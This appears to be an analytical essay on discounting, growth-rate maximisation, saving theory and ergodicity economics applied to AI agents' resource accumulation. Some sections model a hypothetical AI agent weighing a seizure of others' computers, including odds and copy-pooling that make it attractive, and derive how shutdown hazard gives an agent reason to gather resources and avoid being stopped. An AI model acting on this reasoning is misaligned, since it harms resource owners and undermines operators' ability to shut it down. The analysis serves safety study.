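One permanent resource can be better than another even if both have infinite total value. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) discusses a stream of 1 a year and a stream of 2 a year. Without discounting, both add up to infinity, although the second is better in every year. Economists can rank them by the overtaking criterion, under which a stream is better if its running total is ahead from some date onwards. The criterion also works with discounted payments, so an agent that used the hyperbola could still prefer the resource that yields 2.

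Ord goes further and uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers, to give such streams infinite values that can be added and compared. An undiscounted stream of 1 a year is worth ω, an infinite number, and a stream of 2 a year is worth 2ω. Under the hyperbola with H = 1, our resource is worth ln(1 + ω), which is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. Paying 100 for the resource leaves a net value of exactly ln(1 + ω) − 100.

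The overtaking criterion can still produce strange rankings. Compare our resource with one that yields 100 a year for 50 years and then nothing. With H = 1, the temporary resource has a total value of 393 under the hyperbola. The criterion ranks the permanent resource higher, even though its total passes 393 only after about 10^171 years. An analyst can avoid this problem by setting T to the longest time the resource could plausibly last.

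For an agent in reinforcement learning, an infinite total can mean that no best plan exists. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, note that the hyperbola is the only commonly used discount function whose weights sum to infinity. To guarantee a best plan, they must restrict the agent to environments in which the expected value of the remaining rewards shrinks to zero. A resource that pays a constant reward forever breaks this condition. They also suggest an exponent slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite.

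### Why the weights may not add up

The most common error in pricing a resource with a growth-derived function is to add up its payments using the adaptive weights. Adamou and colleagues derived the hyperbolic and hybrid functions for a choice between two single payments. Adding up weighted payments also assumes that a series of payments is worth the sum of what each would be worth alone, which does not follow from maximising the growth rate.

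Suppose an agent with additive dynamics and an adaptive time frame will receive 100 in year one, which is a rate of 100 a year. Someone then offers it another 100, free, to be paid in year eleven. If we discount each payment separately and add the results, the two are worth as much as 109 in year one. If we measure growth up to the last payment, the agent gets 200 in eleven years, or about 18 a year, so the gift appears to make it much worse off. If we measure growth up to the first payment, the gift adds nothing. The model does not define the growth period for an option with several payments, so it gives no basis for choosing among these answers.

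The same ambiguity affects the perpetual resource. Over a long period, the resource adds 1 a year to the agent's additive growth rate. A single payment of H at the end of an H-year horizon has the same rate, so comparing rates values the resource at H, which is 1 when H = 1 and 10 when H = 10. Adding the weights of the hyperbola instead gives the resource an infinite price, which does not follow from the growth criterion alone.

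Fiona, the freelancer, discounts a long project because it delays her next choice. A data centre that earns money while its owner does other things causes no such delay, so it seems the extra discounting should apply to the time an agent spends acquiring a resource, but not to the years in which it collects the income.

Suppose the agent could take a payment in year one or work until year eleven to build the resource, which then yields 1 a year without further work. If r is 5% and the amounts are small compared with the agent's wealth, the finished resource is worth 20 in year eleven. Multiplying by the hybrid weight of 0.055 gives a value of 1.10 in year one. Applying the hybrid to each year's income separately gives only 0.53, because it treats the years after the resource is finished as waiting, even though the agent is free during them. With a fixed time frame, the resource would be worth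 12.1 in year one, so the years of building still reduce the price greatly if the agent could otherwise have used them to earn.

When the time frame is fixed, the discounted values of separate payments can be added together. Under multiplicative dynamics, a payment B that arrives at time t grows to Be^(r(T − t)) by the common end date T. The agent's final wealth is its initial wealth plus interest, plus the sum of these amounts, so the option with the highest total of Be^(−rt) also has the highest growth rate. This holds for payments of any size unless the return depends on wealth, as when the first computers are more useful than later ones. In that case, only small payments can be added this way, because a large one changes the return on later ones.

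A perpetual income is also hard to price by growth rate, because over an infinite period every option grows at the same rate, r. Suppose an agent with wealth of 100 pays 15 for a resource worth 20. In the long run it will be as rich as if it had started with 105. This 5% advantage never disappears, but it raises the growth rate by only about 0.05 percentage points a year over a century, and by 0.005 over a thousand years. It is better to compare the agent's wealth at a late date, where the difference stays visible.

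### Pricing when the agent can trade

So far, we have supposed that an agent with an assumed time preference rate prices resources at that rate. This is usually wrong if the agent can borrow and lend. In *The Theory of Interest*, Fisher (1930) explains why with the example of a landowner who can use a piece of land for farming, forestry or mining.

Farming yields $450 a year forever. Forestry yields nothing for two years, $300 in the third year, $400 in the fourth, and $500 a year after that. Mining yields $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year until the mine runs out after ten years. At a market interest rate of 5%, Fisher values mining at $9,110, farming at $9,000 and forestry at $8,820.

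Even a patient owner does better with the mine than with the farm, although the mine soon runs out. The owner can spend $455.50 each year while the mine's income is high and lend the rest at 5%. By the time the mine is exhausted, the loans have built up to a fund of $9,110, which yields $455.50 a year forever. This income is as steady as the farm's and $5.50 a year higher. An owner who wanted an income with the same timing as the forest's could also do better by opening the mine, with $516 a year in the long run instead of $500.

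The choice therefore separates into two parts. The owner first picks the use with the highest value at the market rate, then borrows or lends to have money when they want to spend it. The owner's patience affects only the second part. Economists call this Fisher's separation result.

The choice of resource depends strongly on the market rate. If we repeat Fisher's calculation at 4%, forestry is worth about $11,290, farming $11,250 and mining $9,450, which reverses the order. An error of one percentage point in the rate can matter more for this choice than any difference in the owners' time preferences.

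Suppose two AI agents can both borrow and lend at 5%, but one has a ρ of 1% and the other a ρ of 20%. Discounting at their own rates, they would price the resource at 100 and 5. But the impatient agent should be willing to pay 19 for it, because it can borrow the 19, pay interest of 0.95 a year out of the resource's income of 1, and keep the remaining 0.05. The patient agent should refuse to pay 21, because lending 21 at 5% would bring in 1.05 a year. Both agents therefore price the resource at 20, the same as a growth maximiser with a fixed time frame and a return of 5%.

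Replacing an assumed ρ with a growth-derived r may therefore leave the price of resources that an agent can trade freely unchanged. Rasmusen makes the related point that any discount function describes what a person wants, while the person's budget depends on market interest rates and not on the discount function. The two agents above may still use the income very differently, since one has reason to save it and the other to spend it.

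Trade also weakens the case for the adaptive functions. Suppose an agent is promised a payment B at the later date and can sell the promise at the earlier date for its market value, Be^(−rD). It then gets its money at the same time under both options and is free to move on, so the two growth periods are equal and the discount function is again e^(−rD). The hyperbola and the hybrid remain relevant if the agent has to do the work itself during the delay.

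An agent that used an adaptive function to price tradeable promises would lose money. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) derives the exponential form by assuming that discounting is consistent over time and that nobody can make a riskless profit by trading. Suppose an agent always prices promises with the hyperbola and H = 1. It would pay a trader 9.09 today for a promise of 100 in ten years, and sell the trader its own promise of 16.67 in five years for 2.78 today. After five years, the trader can use the 16.67 to buy the agent's promise of 100 in another five years. That 100 covers what the trader owes, so the trader keeps the 6.31 difference between the first day's two payments.

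Separation also limits what an analyst can learn from an agent's choices about money. Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing*, point out that if people in an experiment take market interest rates into account, their choices reveal those rates, not their own discount rates. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, likewise treat choices between earlier and later money as measuring the return people require, which depends only partly on time preference. An AI agent that turned down 100 now for 106 next year might have a low ρ or might just be unable to earn more than 6% elsewhere.

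The result depends on a market that few agents have. Fisher assumes that the owner can borrow and lend any amount without risk, and accepts that someone cut off from a free loan market might not choose the use with the highest present value. A partial market narrows the range of prices but doesn't set a single price. If an agent can lend at 5% but has to pay 10% to borrow, it should be willing to pay at least 10 for our resource, since the income would cover the interest on a loan of that size, and at most 20, since lending 20 would earn the same income. Its own time preference can matter only between those limits.

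If the agent can't borrow, lend, or sell the resource, its own ρ determines what the resource is worth to it, so the two agents above again value it at 100 and 5. This could apply to an AI agent whose operators let it use a cluster of computers for its task but give it no access to money. The discount factor that a programmer chose could then change the value of the same computers to the agent twentyfold.

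## Deciding whether the agent spends or accumulates

An analyst can know what an agent would give up to get a resource without knowing what the agent will do with it afterwards. To find out which agents keep accumulating, the analyst has to ask what they want the wealth for.

Spending here means using resources on the agent's final goal, so they no longer produce growth. A chess-playing robot spends when it pays for the electricity to play a game, and invests when it buys a server to rent out. An agent with a goal other than its own wealth must eventually spend, because resources it never uses add nothing to the goal.

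### An agent that never spends

An agent that maximises the growth rate of its wealth has no such reason to spend. If its wealth earns r and it spends a share s each year, its wealth grows at r − s, which is highest when s is zero. Spending nothing also maximises growth under additive dynamics, where Adamou and colleagues liken the growth rate to income less consumption. The agent will still pay for repairs and electricity that keep its investments running, since these raise its growth. But Adamou and colleagues apply the growth criterion only to choices between payments, not to how much anyone should consume, so the agent that never spends is an extrapolation from their model.

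This agent values wealth as an end in itself, so its resource gathering is not evidence for Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which is about agents that gather resources as a means to other goals.

### The saving problem

An agent with an outside goal must decide how fast to spend. Ramsey solved this problem in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), first for a nation and then for an individual. In the simplest version, the agent's wealth earns a risk-free return r, and spending at a rate c contributes u(c) to its goal. The agent chooses its spending over time to maximise the total of e^(−ρt)u(c).

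The more the agent already spends, the less an extra unit of spending usually contributes, and η measures how quickly that contribution falls. A 1% rise in spending lowers it by about η%. Doubling the agent's spending halves the next unit's contribution if η = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if η = 2.

As in Samuelson's model, under the best plan the contribution of an extra unit falls at the rate r − ρ, because otherwise the agent could do better by moving some spending to another date. This happens when spending grows at (r − ρ)/η. If the agent always spends the same share of its wealth, its wealth grows at that rate too, and the share must be

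r − (r − ρ)/η.

*Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* uses this formula for a philanthropist deciding how fast to give money away. Econ-ARK's *Consumption Under Perfect Foresight and CRRA Utility* derives it as an approximation for discrete periods. That derivation uses ρ for η and ϑ for the time preference rate, so copying the formula without translating the symbols will give the wrong answer.

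The table shows what happens to an initial wealth of 100 when η = 1 and r = 5%. In this case the share spent is ρ.

| Agent | Share spent per year | Growth of wealth per year | Wealth after 100 years | Yearly spending, at first and after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 2% | 2% | 3% | 2,009 | 2 and 40 |
| ρ = 5% | 5% | 0% | 100 | 5 and 5 |
| ρ = 8% | 8% | −3% | 5 | 8 and 0.4 |
| Never spends | 0% | 5% | 14,841 | 0 and 0 |

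After a century, the patient agent has about 20 times its initial wealth, the impatient agent has a twentieth, and the agent that never spends has 148 times. An agent accumulates wealth when ρ is below r and runs it down when ρ is above r, whatever the value of η. A higher η only slows the change. With η = 2, the patient agent's wealth grows to 4.5 times its initial level over the century, and the impatient agent's falls to 0.22 times.

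Since the threshold depends on r, a discount factor that keeps a weak agent from accumulating wealth may not do the same for a more capable one. An agent with γ = 0.90 per year has a ρ of 10.5%, so at a return of 5% its wealth shrinks by about 5.5% a year. If better hardware raises its return to 20%, its wealth grows by 9.5% a year with the same discount factor. The length of a step also matters. With γ = 0.99 per day, ρ is about 367% a year, and the wealth of an agent earning 5% a year would halve in ten weeks.

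The wealth in the formula includes the present value of future earnings. Suppose the agent with a ρ of 8% owns 100 and also earns 5 a year from work, forever. At 5% interest those earnings are worth another 100, so it spends 8% of 200, or 16 a year, instead of 8. After 23 years it has used up the 100 it owned and has to borrow against its earnings. Ramsey expected an impatient saver to keep borrowing, if lenders allowed it, until it could barely live on what was left of its earnings after paying interest.

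### Deadlines and goals that an agent can complete

An agent with an outside goal may also stop accumulating because its time is running out. Ramsey showed that a person with a long enough but limited life saves at first and later runs the savings down. If η = 1 and the agent has no use for anything left over at the end, the share it spends with T years remaining is

ρ/(1 − e^(−ρT)).

With ρ = 2% and r = 5%, this share is below the return only while more than 25.5 years remain. An agent with a century to work accumulates for about the first 74 years, but an agent with a twenty-year task runs its wealth down from the start. Without discounting, the share is 1/T, so an agent with a one-year task would begin by accumulating only if its return were above 100% a year. Short tasks can therefore limit accumulation more than impatience does, as long as the agent doesn't care what happens after the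 task ends.

Some goals also need only a limited amount of resources. Ramsey called the highest rate of enjoyment a community could obtain "bliss", and thought the community should save heavily to reach it. In his illustration, a family that doesn't discount the future and reaches bliss at £5,000 a year should save about £300 out of an income of £500. Once its income reaches £5,000, more capital would not increase its enjoyment. This suggests that an AI agent whose goal is to keep one building at a steady temperature would have no use for further resources once it could do so reliably, though how much it needs depends on the risks it faces.

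### When returns to spending are constant

The formula for the share fails when each unit of spending contributes as much as the last, so that η = 0. For example, suppose an agent receives the same reward for every game of chess it wins and can always enter another at the same cost. A unit of wealth invested for t years pays for e^(rt) times as many games as it would today, and the agent weights them by e^(−ρt). Waiting therefore multiplies the value of that unit by e^((r − ρ)t).

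If ρ is above r, this factor falls with time and the agent spends everything at once. If r is above ρ, the factor rises for ever, so the agent postpones all its spending. With r = 5% and ρ = 2%, each century of waiting makes a unit worth 20 times as much. Without a deadline there is no best date to start, so the agent never starts spending. The agent in Hutter's example also waits for ever, but it doesn't discount, whereas this one discounts more slowly than its wealth grows.

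Slightly diminishing returns do not remove the problem. According to Econ-ARK, the saving problem has a solution only if the desired growth rate of spending is below the interest rate. With r = 5% and ρ = 2%, this requires η to be above 0.6. At η = 0.5, the formula gives a spending rate of −1% of wealth a year, which is a sign that no best plan exists.

An agent caught in this trap accumulates as fast as one that values wealth for its own sake, so an observer could not tell them apart by their wealth. A credible deadline would distinguish them, because the chess player would spend everything just before it and the growth maximiser would spend nothing. A long period without spending is only weak evidence that an agent will never spend. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) finds that when funders support the same cause but differ in patience,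 the patient ones often invest everything for a long time before they spend any of it.

### What replacing the discount function changes

The saving formula cannot be adapted to growth-derived discounting by replacing ρ with r, even though the discount function e^(−rD) resembles e^(−ρt) with a different rate. With that substitution, the agent would spend exactly its income and keep its wealth constant, but the growth maximiser's wealth grows 148-fold in a century.

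The mistake is to treat a discount function for money as one for satisfaction, although Ramsey separated the two in 1928. If they can borrow and lend at 5%, the three savers in the table and the growth maximiser with a fixed time frame all discount money at that rate, yet their wealth after a century ranges from 5 to 14,841.

The two agents behave differently because they have different goals. An agent with assumed exponential discounting and an outside goal stops accumulating if its discount rate ρ is above its return r. The growth maximiser has no ρ to compare with r, so there is no return below which it stops accumulating, and a deadline or completed goal wouldn't give it a reason to spend either. Replacing assumed exponential discounting with the growth criterion therefore changes the objective as much as the discount function. To isolate the effect of discounting, an analyst has to keep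 the outside goal in the model. Fisher's separation result then implies that, for an agent that can trade freely, using r to price its resources doesn't change how much it saves.

An extremely patient saver can accumulate nearly as much wealth as the growth maximiser. With η = 1 and ρ = 0.1%, its wealth after a century is 134 times its starting wealth.

### Which agents end up with the resources

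Even if most agents are impatient, the patient ones may eventually own most of the wealth. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth, with r = 5%, η = 1, and rates of time preference of 2% and 8%. After a century, the patient agent has 99.8% of their combined wealth. If the rates are instead 2% and 3%, the patient agent's share grows more slowly, reaching 73% after one century and 99.3% after five.

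Ramsey ended his paper by predicting a society of two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) confirmed a version of this prediction for households that cannot borrow. In the model's only steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

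Whether an agent accumulates can depend on which other agents are in the market, because the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. In the steady state, the return net of depreciation equals the time preference rate of the most patient household. An agent with a ρ of 3% accumulates while the return is 5%, but starts to run its wealth down once more patient agents have pushed the return below 3%.

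Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, prove that the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time. Their model uses continuous time, and its households live forever, foresee all future prices, and have constant time preference rates. The result can fail when households can act only at separate dates. Mitra and Sorger cite an example in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

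If the return does not fall, several patient agents can keep accumulating resources at the same time. Takashi Hayashi notes that a constant interest rate divides households into those whose wealth shrinks towards nothing and those whose wealth grows without limit. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect something like this if AI automates all work. In the past, extra capital lost value when there were too few workers to use it, which held back its owners. Full automation would remove that limit, and they think the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated investors in AI would probably end up in control. Their forecast is about human investors, so applying it to AI agents also requires assuming that the agents can own resources or keep control of them.

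Accurate beliefs can also make up for impatience. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that under certain conditions a trader's discount factor and beliefs entirely determine whether it survives in the long run. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives each trader a survival index, the logarithm of its discount factor minus a measure of how far its beliefs are from the truth. If a trader's index is below the highest one, its consumption eventually falls to zero.

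For example, suppose traders can bet once a year on an event with a probability of 50%. A trader who believes the probability is 60% keeps betting too much on one side, which lowers its index by about 0.020. Raising its ρ by two percentage points would have about the same effect. If its ρ is 2%, it does slightly worse than a trader with correct beliefs and a ρ of 4%.

The result requires complete markets, in which traders can buy a claim on any possible event, and an economy whose total resources stay within fixed bounds. In a growing economy, η matters too. At a return of 5%, the wealth of an agent with a ρ of 2% and η = 3 grows at 1% a year, while the wealth of a less patient agent, with a ρ of 3% and η = 1, grows at 2%. In these models, η also measures risk aversion. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, likewise finds that survival depends on patience, beliefs and risk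 aversion together.

If markets are incomplete, even a patient trader with correct beliefs can disappear from the market. Blume and Easley explain that over-optimistic traders can bid up an asset's price so far that better-informed traders sensibly spend more now and save less. Governments can also change who holds capital. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) models how public debt, a tax on labour income or a capital subsidy can let less patient people keep some capital.

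Survival by consumption is defined in a way that does not fit an agent that never spends. But Blume and Easley also describe selection among fixed rules for saving and investing, which they measure by share of wealth. In that setting, a trader with the highest savings rate and correctly chosen investments eventually holds all the wealth. By inference, a growth maximiser earning the same return as its rivals would overtake even very patient spenders. If it started with the same wealth as the agent whose ρ is 2%, it would hold 88% of their combined wealth after a century.

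Selection of this kind predicts who will hold resources, but not what any particular agent wants. The economist Armen Alchian wrote in 1950 that the market rewards success regardless of the reasoning or motivation behind it (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). An agent that holds a lot of computing power might value wealth for itself, be saving for a distant goal, or have operators who require it to reinvest. Alchian also compared the market to a race in which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf", so an agent can win by being more patient than its rivals, even if it isn't very patient.

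Competition does not make an impatient agent patient. An agent with a ρ of 8% and a return of 5% still best serves its own goal by spending down its wealth, even though it ends up with almost none. Blume and Easley describe a similar conflict in Dutta and Radner's model of firms. Firms that maximise the expected value of dividends to their owners limit the earnings they keep, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts them. Firms that follow certain other rules have a chance of surviving indefinitely. After a long time, nearly all the surviving firms may be ones that did not maximise value for their owners.

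## Adding the risk of loss and shutdown

So far, every payment has been certain and every return steady. In practice, an agent may lose the resources it gathers, and its operators may shut it down. The risk of loss changes the quantity that a growth maximiser should maximise, while the possibility of shutdown affects how much weight an agent should give to the future.

### Growth along a single sequence of outcomes

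Growth-derived discounting is part of a research programme called ergodicity economics. The programme's standard example, from *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014), is an agent that repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies its wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. Expected wealth rises by 5% a toss, since the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But the agent lives through only one sequence of tosses, and in a long sequence about half are tails. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so wealth typically falls by about 5% a toss.

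To derive the general rule, let R₁, R₂ and so on be the factors by which successive tosses multiply wealth. After T tosses, wealth is W₀R₁R₂…R_T. Taking logarithms and dividing by T gives

(1/T) ln(W_T/W₀) = (1/T)(ln R₁ + ln R₂ + … + ln R_T).

The left side is the growth rate of the agent's wealth. The right side is an average of independent draws, which approaches the expected value of ln R as T increases. An agent that wants the fastest long-run growth under multiplicative dynamics should therefore maximise expected log wealth. For the coin, the expected change in log wealth is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or −0.053 a toss, so the agent should refuse to play. Under additive dynamics, the same argument applies to a sum instead of a product, so the agent should maximise the expected change in wealth.

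In this literature, a quantity is ergodic if its average over time in one long run equals its average across many runs. In the coin game, the change in log wealth at each toss is ergodic, but wealth itself is not.

*The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics* (Collins, 2024) simulated 10,000 players who each started with $100 and tossed the coin 100 times. About 86% of them lost money, and the median player finished with $0.52. The mean was $22,303, but one player held 53% of the total. The expected value is about $13,150, so even an average over 10,000 players estimates it poorly.

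The agent may do better by staking only part of its wealth. If it stakes a fraction f, heads multiplies its wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f. Expected log wealth is highest at f = 1/4, where wealth typically grows by 0.6% a toss. At f = 1/2 it typically doesn't grow, and above that it shrinks. John Kelly proposed this way of sizing bets in 1956. As *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* explains, Kelly saw that a gambler who maximised expected wealth would put everything on one horse in every race and be ruined by the first loss.

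### A risky seizure of resources

Suppose an AI agent could try to take over computers that belong to someone else. It has an even chance of multiplying its holdings by 10 and an even chance of keeping only 5% of them. Its expected holdings rise fivefold, but its expected log holdings change by

½ ln 10 + ½ ln 0.05 = −0.35.

An agent that kept making such attempts would typically lose about 29% of its holdings each time, so a growth maximiser declines. It would accept if the terms were slightly better, with either more than 10% of its holdings kept after a failure or a chance of success above 57%.

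The refusal also depends on the attempt putting all the agent's holdings at risk. If the agent could choose how much to stake at the same odds, it would stake 47% of its holdings and typically grow by 70% per attempt. An agent with holdings of 100 refuses a seizure that would gain it 900 or lose it 95, but an agent with 107 should accept the same possible gain and loss, because failure would leave it with 12 instead of 5. This suggests that a growth maximiser becomes more willing to attempt a seizure of a given size as its holdings increase.

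Copies of the agent can also change the answer. Suppose two copies with the same goal make separate attempts and then pool what they have. Together they have a quarter chance of multiplying their holdings by 10, a half chance of multiplying them by about 5, and a quarter chance of keeping 5%. The expected change in log holdings is now +0.63, so they should both try.

Collins makes a similar point about genes. In one of his simulations, a coin toss determines whether parents with a certain gene have an average of 1.5 or 0.6 offspring. If each parent gets its own toss, carriers of the gene increase by about 5% a generation and outnumber a cautious type that always has one offspring. If a single toss applies to the whole lineage each generation, the lineage eventually dies out. Copies of an AI system may be closer to the second case, since they share weaknesses and often have the same operators.

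A growth maximiser under multiplicative dynamics refuses any repeated gamble that could leave it with nothing, however small the chance and however large the prize, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If each attempt carries a 1% chance of total loss, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. *Analyzing Sequential Betting with a Kelly-Inspired Convective-Diffusion Equation* shows that as a gambler comes closer to risking everything on a favourable bet, the typical growth rate falls towards minus infinity while mean wealth keeps rising.

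Additive dynamics offer no such protection. Collins also simulated a game in which heads adds $50 and tails takes away $40. After 100 tosses the median player had $600, but 5,433 of the 10,000 players had fallen below zero at some point. An agent that maximised additive growth would accept this game unless its model also included the rule that bankrupt players have to stop.

### Shutdown as a hazard

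Suppose an agent maximises its expected total reward, and its operators have a constant chance h of shutting it down each year. If the agent knows h, this risk has the same effect as exponential discounting at a rate of about h, with a yearly discount factor of γ = 1 − h.

A resource that yields 1 at the start of every year the agent is running has an expected total yield of

1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … = 1/h.

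This is 10 if h is 10% and 100 if h is 1%. By making shutdown less likely, the agent can therefore make its computers ten times as valuable to itself without acquiring more, which gives it a reason to gather resources. An agent with twice the resources also loses twice as much when its operators stop it, so having resources gives it a reason to avoid shutdown.

The strength of this link depends on how patient the agent is. If the agent also has a time preference rate of ρ, the resource is worth 1/(h + ρ), treating h as a continuous rate.

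| ρ per year | Value at h = 10% | Value at h = 1% | Share of the yield the agent would give up for the lower hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| 5% | 6.7 | 16.7 | 60% |
| 20% | 3.3 | 4.8 | 30% |

A programmer who chooses a discount factor is therefore also choosing how much survival is worth to the agent.

The hazard also adds to the time preference rate in the saving problem with η = 1, so wealth grows at r − ρ − h. With a return of 5% and a ρ of 2%, the agent's wealth shrinks by 7% a year if h is 10% and grows by 2% a year if h is 1%. An agent that was running down its resources could start to accumulate them just because its operators became less likely to stop it.

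These results assume that the resources do nothing for the agent's goal after a shutdown. If a successor would use them for the same goal, the agent has no reason to discount for shutdown. The results for the resource's value also assume that the agent can't sell it. A buyer who doesn't face the hazard would pay 20 for the perpetual income at an interest rate of 5%, whatever the seller's chance of being switched off.

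Gathering resources might make a shutdown more likely if it alarms the operators. Suppose an agent with no time preference could double its yearly yield, but doing so would raise h from 5% to 10%. The value of the resource would stay at 20, so the agent would gain nothing. An agent with a ρ of 5% would gain from the same doubling as long as h stayed below 15%. The threat of shutdown deters the impatient agent less because it cares less about survival.

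h can also be added to r in the growth-derived discount function if the hazard threatens only the later payment. A growth maximiser is almost indifferent to risk when payments are small compared with its wealth, so with a fixed time frame its discount function is approximately e^(−(r + h)D). Large payments need an additional allowance for risk. For example, ignoring growth, a growth maximiser with wealth of 100 would need an even chance of 300 to give up a certain 100, whereas an agent indifferent to risk would need an even chance of 200.

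A shutdown is different because it ends the growth of the agent's wealth. If we count it as zero wealth, expected log wealth is minus infinity for any positive h, so the agent is indifferent between a hazard of 10% and one of 1%. If we count only the sequences in which the agent survives, h has no effect and the agent has no reason to avoid shutdown. The growth criterion alone doesn't give survival a finite positive value. To get one, an analyst has to add an assumption, such as a fixed loss from shutdown or a goal outside the agent's wealth.

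### Time-average growth in reinforcement learning

Researchers have begun to train reinforcement-learning agents to maximise growth over time. The review *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route earns 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

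This example doesn't require a new objective, because the expected total over many trips already favours the safe route. For N trips, the expected total is 8,910(1 − 0.99^N) on the direct route and 80N on the safe one, so the safe route is better for 23 or more trips. If the robot discounts each trip by a constant factor, it should choose the safe route when that factor is above 0.92. But if the robot can use the time it saves to make more trips, the direct route stays ahead for about 1,900 time steps.

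The coin game is a harder case, because staking everything maximises expected wealth however long the game lasts. In an experiment reported by Baumann and colleagues, agents trained with proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm, did better than agents that always staked everything, but they still finished with less than they started with. Average-reward reinforcement learning, which maximises the average reward per step over an unlimited period, would not solve the problem either, because it takes the expected value before averaging over time.

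One remedy in the review is to learn a transformation of the agent's past returns and reward the agent for increases in the transformed value. The transformation plays the same role as the logarithm in the coin game. With it, the same algorithm learned to win that game and did better at cart-pole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and at reacher, in which it steers a simulated arm to a target. The method needs a record of returns before it can update the agent.

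Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, instead give the agent a mixed objective:

(1 − λ) × expected discounted reward + λ × time-average growth rate.

Since the agent doesn't know the growth rate, the researchers estimate it by adding up N successive rewards and taking the Nth root of the total's absolute value, keeping the total's sign. They tested the method against multi-step Q-learning, a standard algorithm equivalent to setting λ to zero. Every non-zero λ they tried gave better results in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, and most did in cart-pole.

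These results are only weak evidence that growth is the right objective. Sheng and Baumann describe the rewards in cart-pole as relatively ergodic, so maximising growth should make little difference there. Taking a root also shrinks large totals more than small ones, which might improve learning for other reasons. The first term of their objective still contains the discount factor γ, so they assume exponential discounting and add growth to it, rather than deriving the discounting from growth.

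A third approach leaves the rewards unchanged and makes the agent face the same choice many times within each training episode, so that it experiences compounding. Suppose a safe action leaves wealth unchanged and a risky one multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.6. An agent that maximises expected wealth takes the risk when the chance of a loss is below 56%, while one that maximises growth takes it only below 44%. In experiments of this type, repeating the choice moved the point at which agents switched to the safe action from the expected-value threshold to about the growth threshold.

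Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried these methods only on fairly simple tasks, none of which tests whether an agent gathers resources for another goal or resists shutdown. They cite the discounting model of Adamou and colleagues but call its connection to reinforcement learning an open research question.

### The dispute over ergodicity economics

Paul Samuelson, whose discounting model economists still use, was also the best-known critic of Kelly's rule. He objected mainly that maximising expected log wealth is right only for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. Suppose instead that the value of an agent's holdings to its goal is proportional to their square root, so that η = 0.5. The attempted seizure then multiplies expected value by ½(√10 + √0.05), or 1.69, so the agent should try it. So should an agent with any constant η below about 0.9. This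 includes a chess player for whom each unit of wealth always buys the same number of games, since its η is zero.

The two rules still differ when the agent repeats the attempt. After ten attempts, the expected value for the agent with η = 0.5 is 193 times its starting level, but the agent has only a 38% chance of having more than it started with. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (2011, a reprint of a 1971 paper), Samuelson calls it a "fallacy" to believe that a long sequence makes Kelly's rule approximately right for other utility functions. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, he accepted that someone who maximises mean log wealth "will, with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me", but he defended acting on his own taste for risk.

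Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends Kelly's rule as a practical investment strategy but agrees that the objections are theoretically correct. He describes a simulation in which 1,000 gamblers each started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, with an average profit of 14% on the money staked. Using Kelly's rule, the median gambler finished with $17,269, and 166 gamblers finished with more than $100,000. But 130 failed to make a profit, and the unluckiest finished with $18. Staking half as much reduced the median to $8,043 and the number who failed to make a profit to 46.

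Ziemba also cites a reply by the economist Harry Markowitz. With probability one, the investor with the higher expected log return eventually takes a permanent lead. Markowitz thought this showed that the investor does better in the long run, but not that someone with a limited life and spending needs should follow the same strategy.

Peters and Adamou start from a similar idea. Their agent chooses the option that, after a long enough wait, is almost certain to leave it richer than any alternative would. They argue that expected utility theory lacks a principled way to choose a utility function, and that the dynamics of wealth can supply one. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, concedes that Samuelson's objection will not persuade anyone who rejects expected utility theory in the first place. The objection is still strong for an AI agent with an outside goal, because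 that goal, not the way wealth grows, determines how much additional resources are worth.

In *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) dispute the claim that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. They point out that the theory ranks uncertain outcomes and doesn't require anyone to experience the average. They also offer a counterexample in which an agent starts with $10,000 and goes through three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, so the agent is sure to finish with a thousandth of a cent. Process B has a 99.99% chance each round of multiplying wealth by 10, and otherwise multiplies it by 10^(−200,000). The agent has a 99.97% chance of finishing B with $10 million.

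Almost everyone would choose B, but A has the higher expected growth rate. In powers of ten per round, the rate is −3 for A and about −19 for B, because the rare disaster is so extreme. An expected utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would also choose A, but expected utility theory permits other utility functions.

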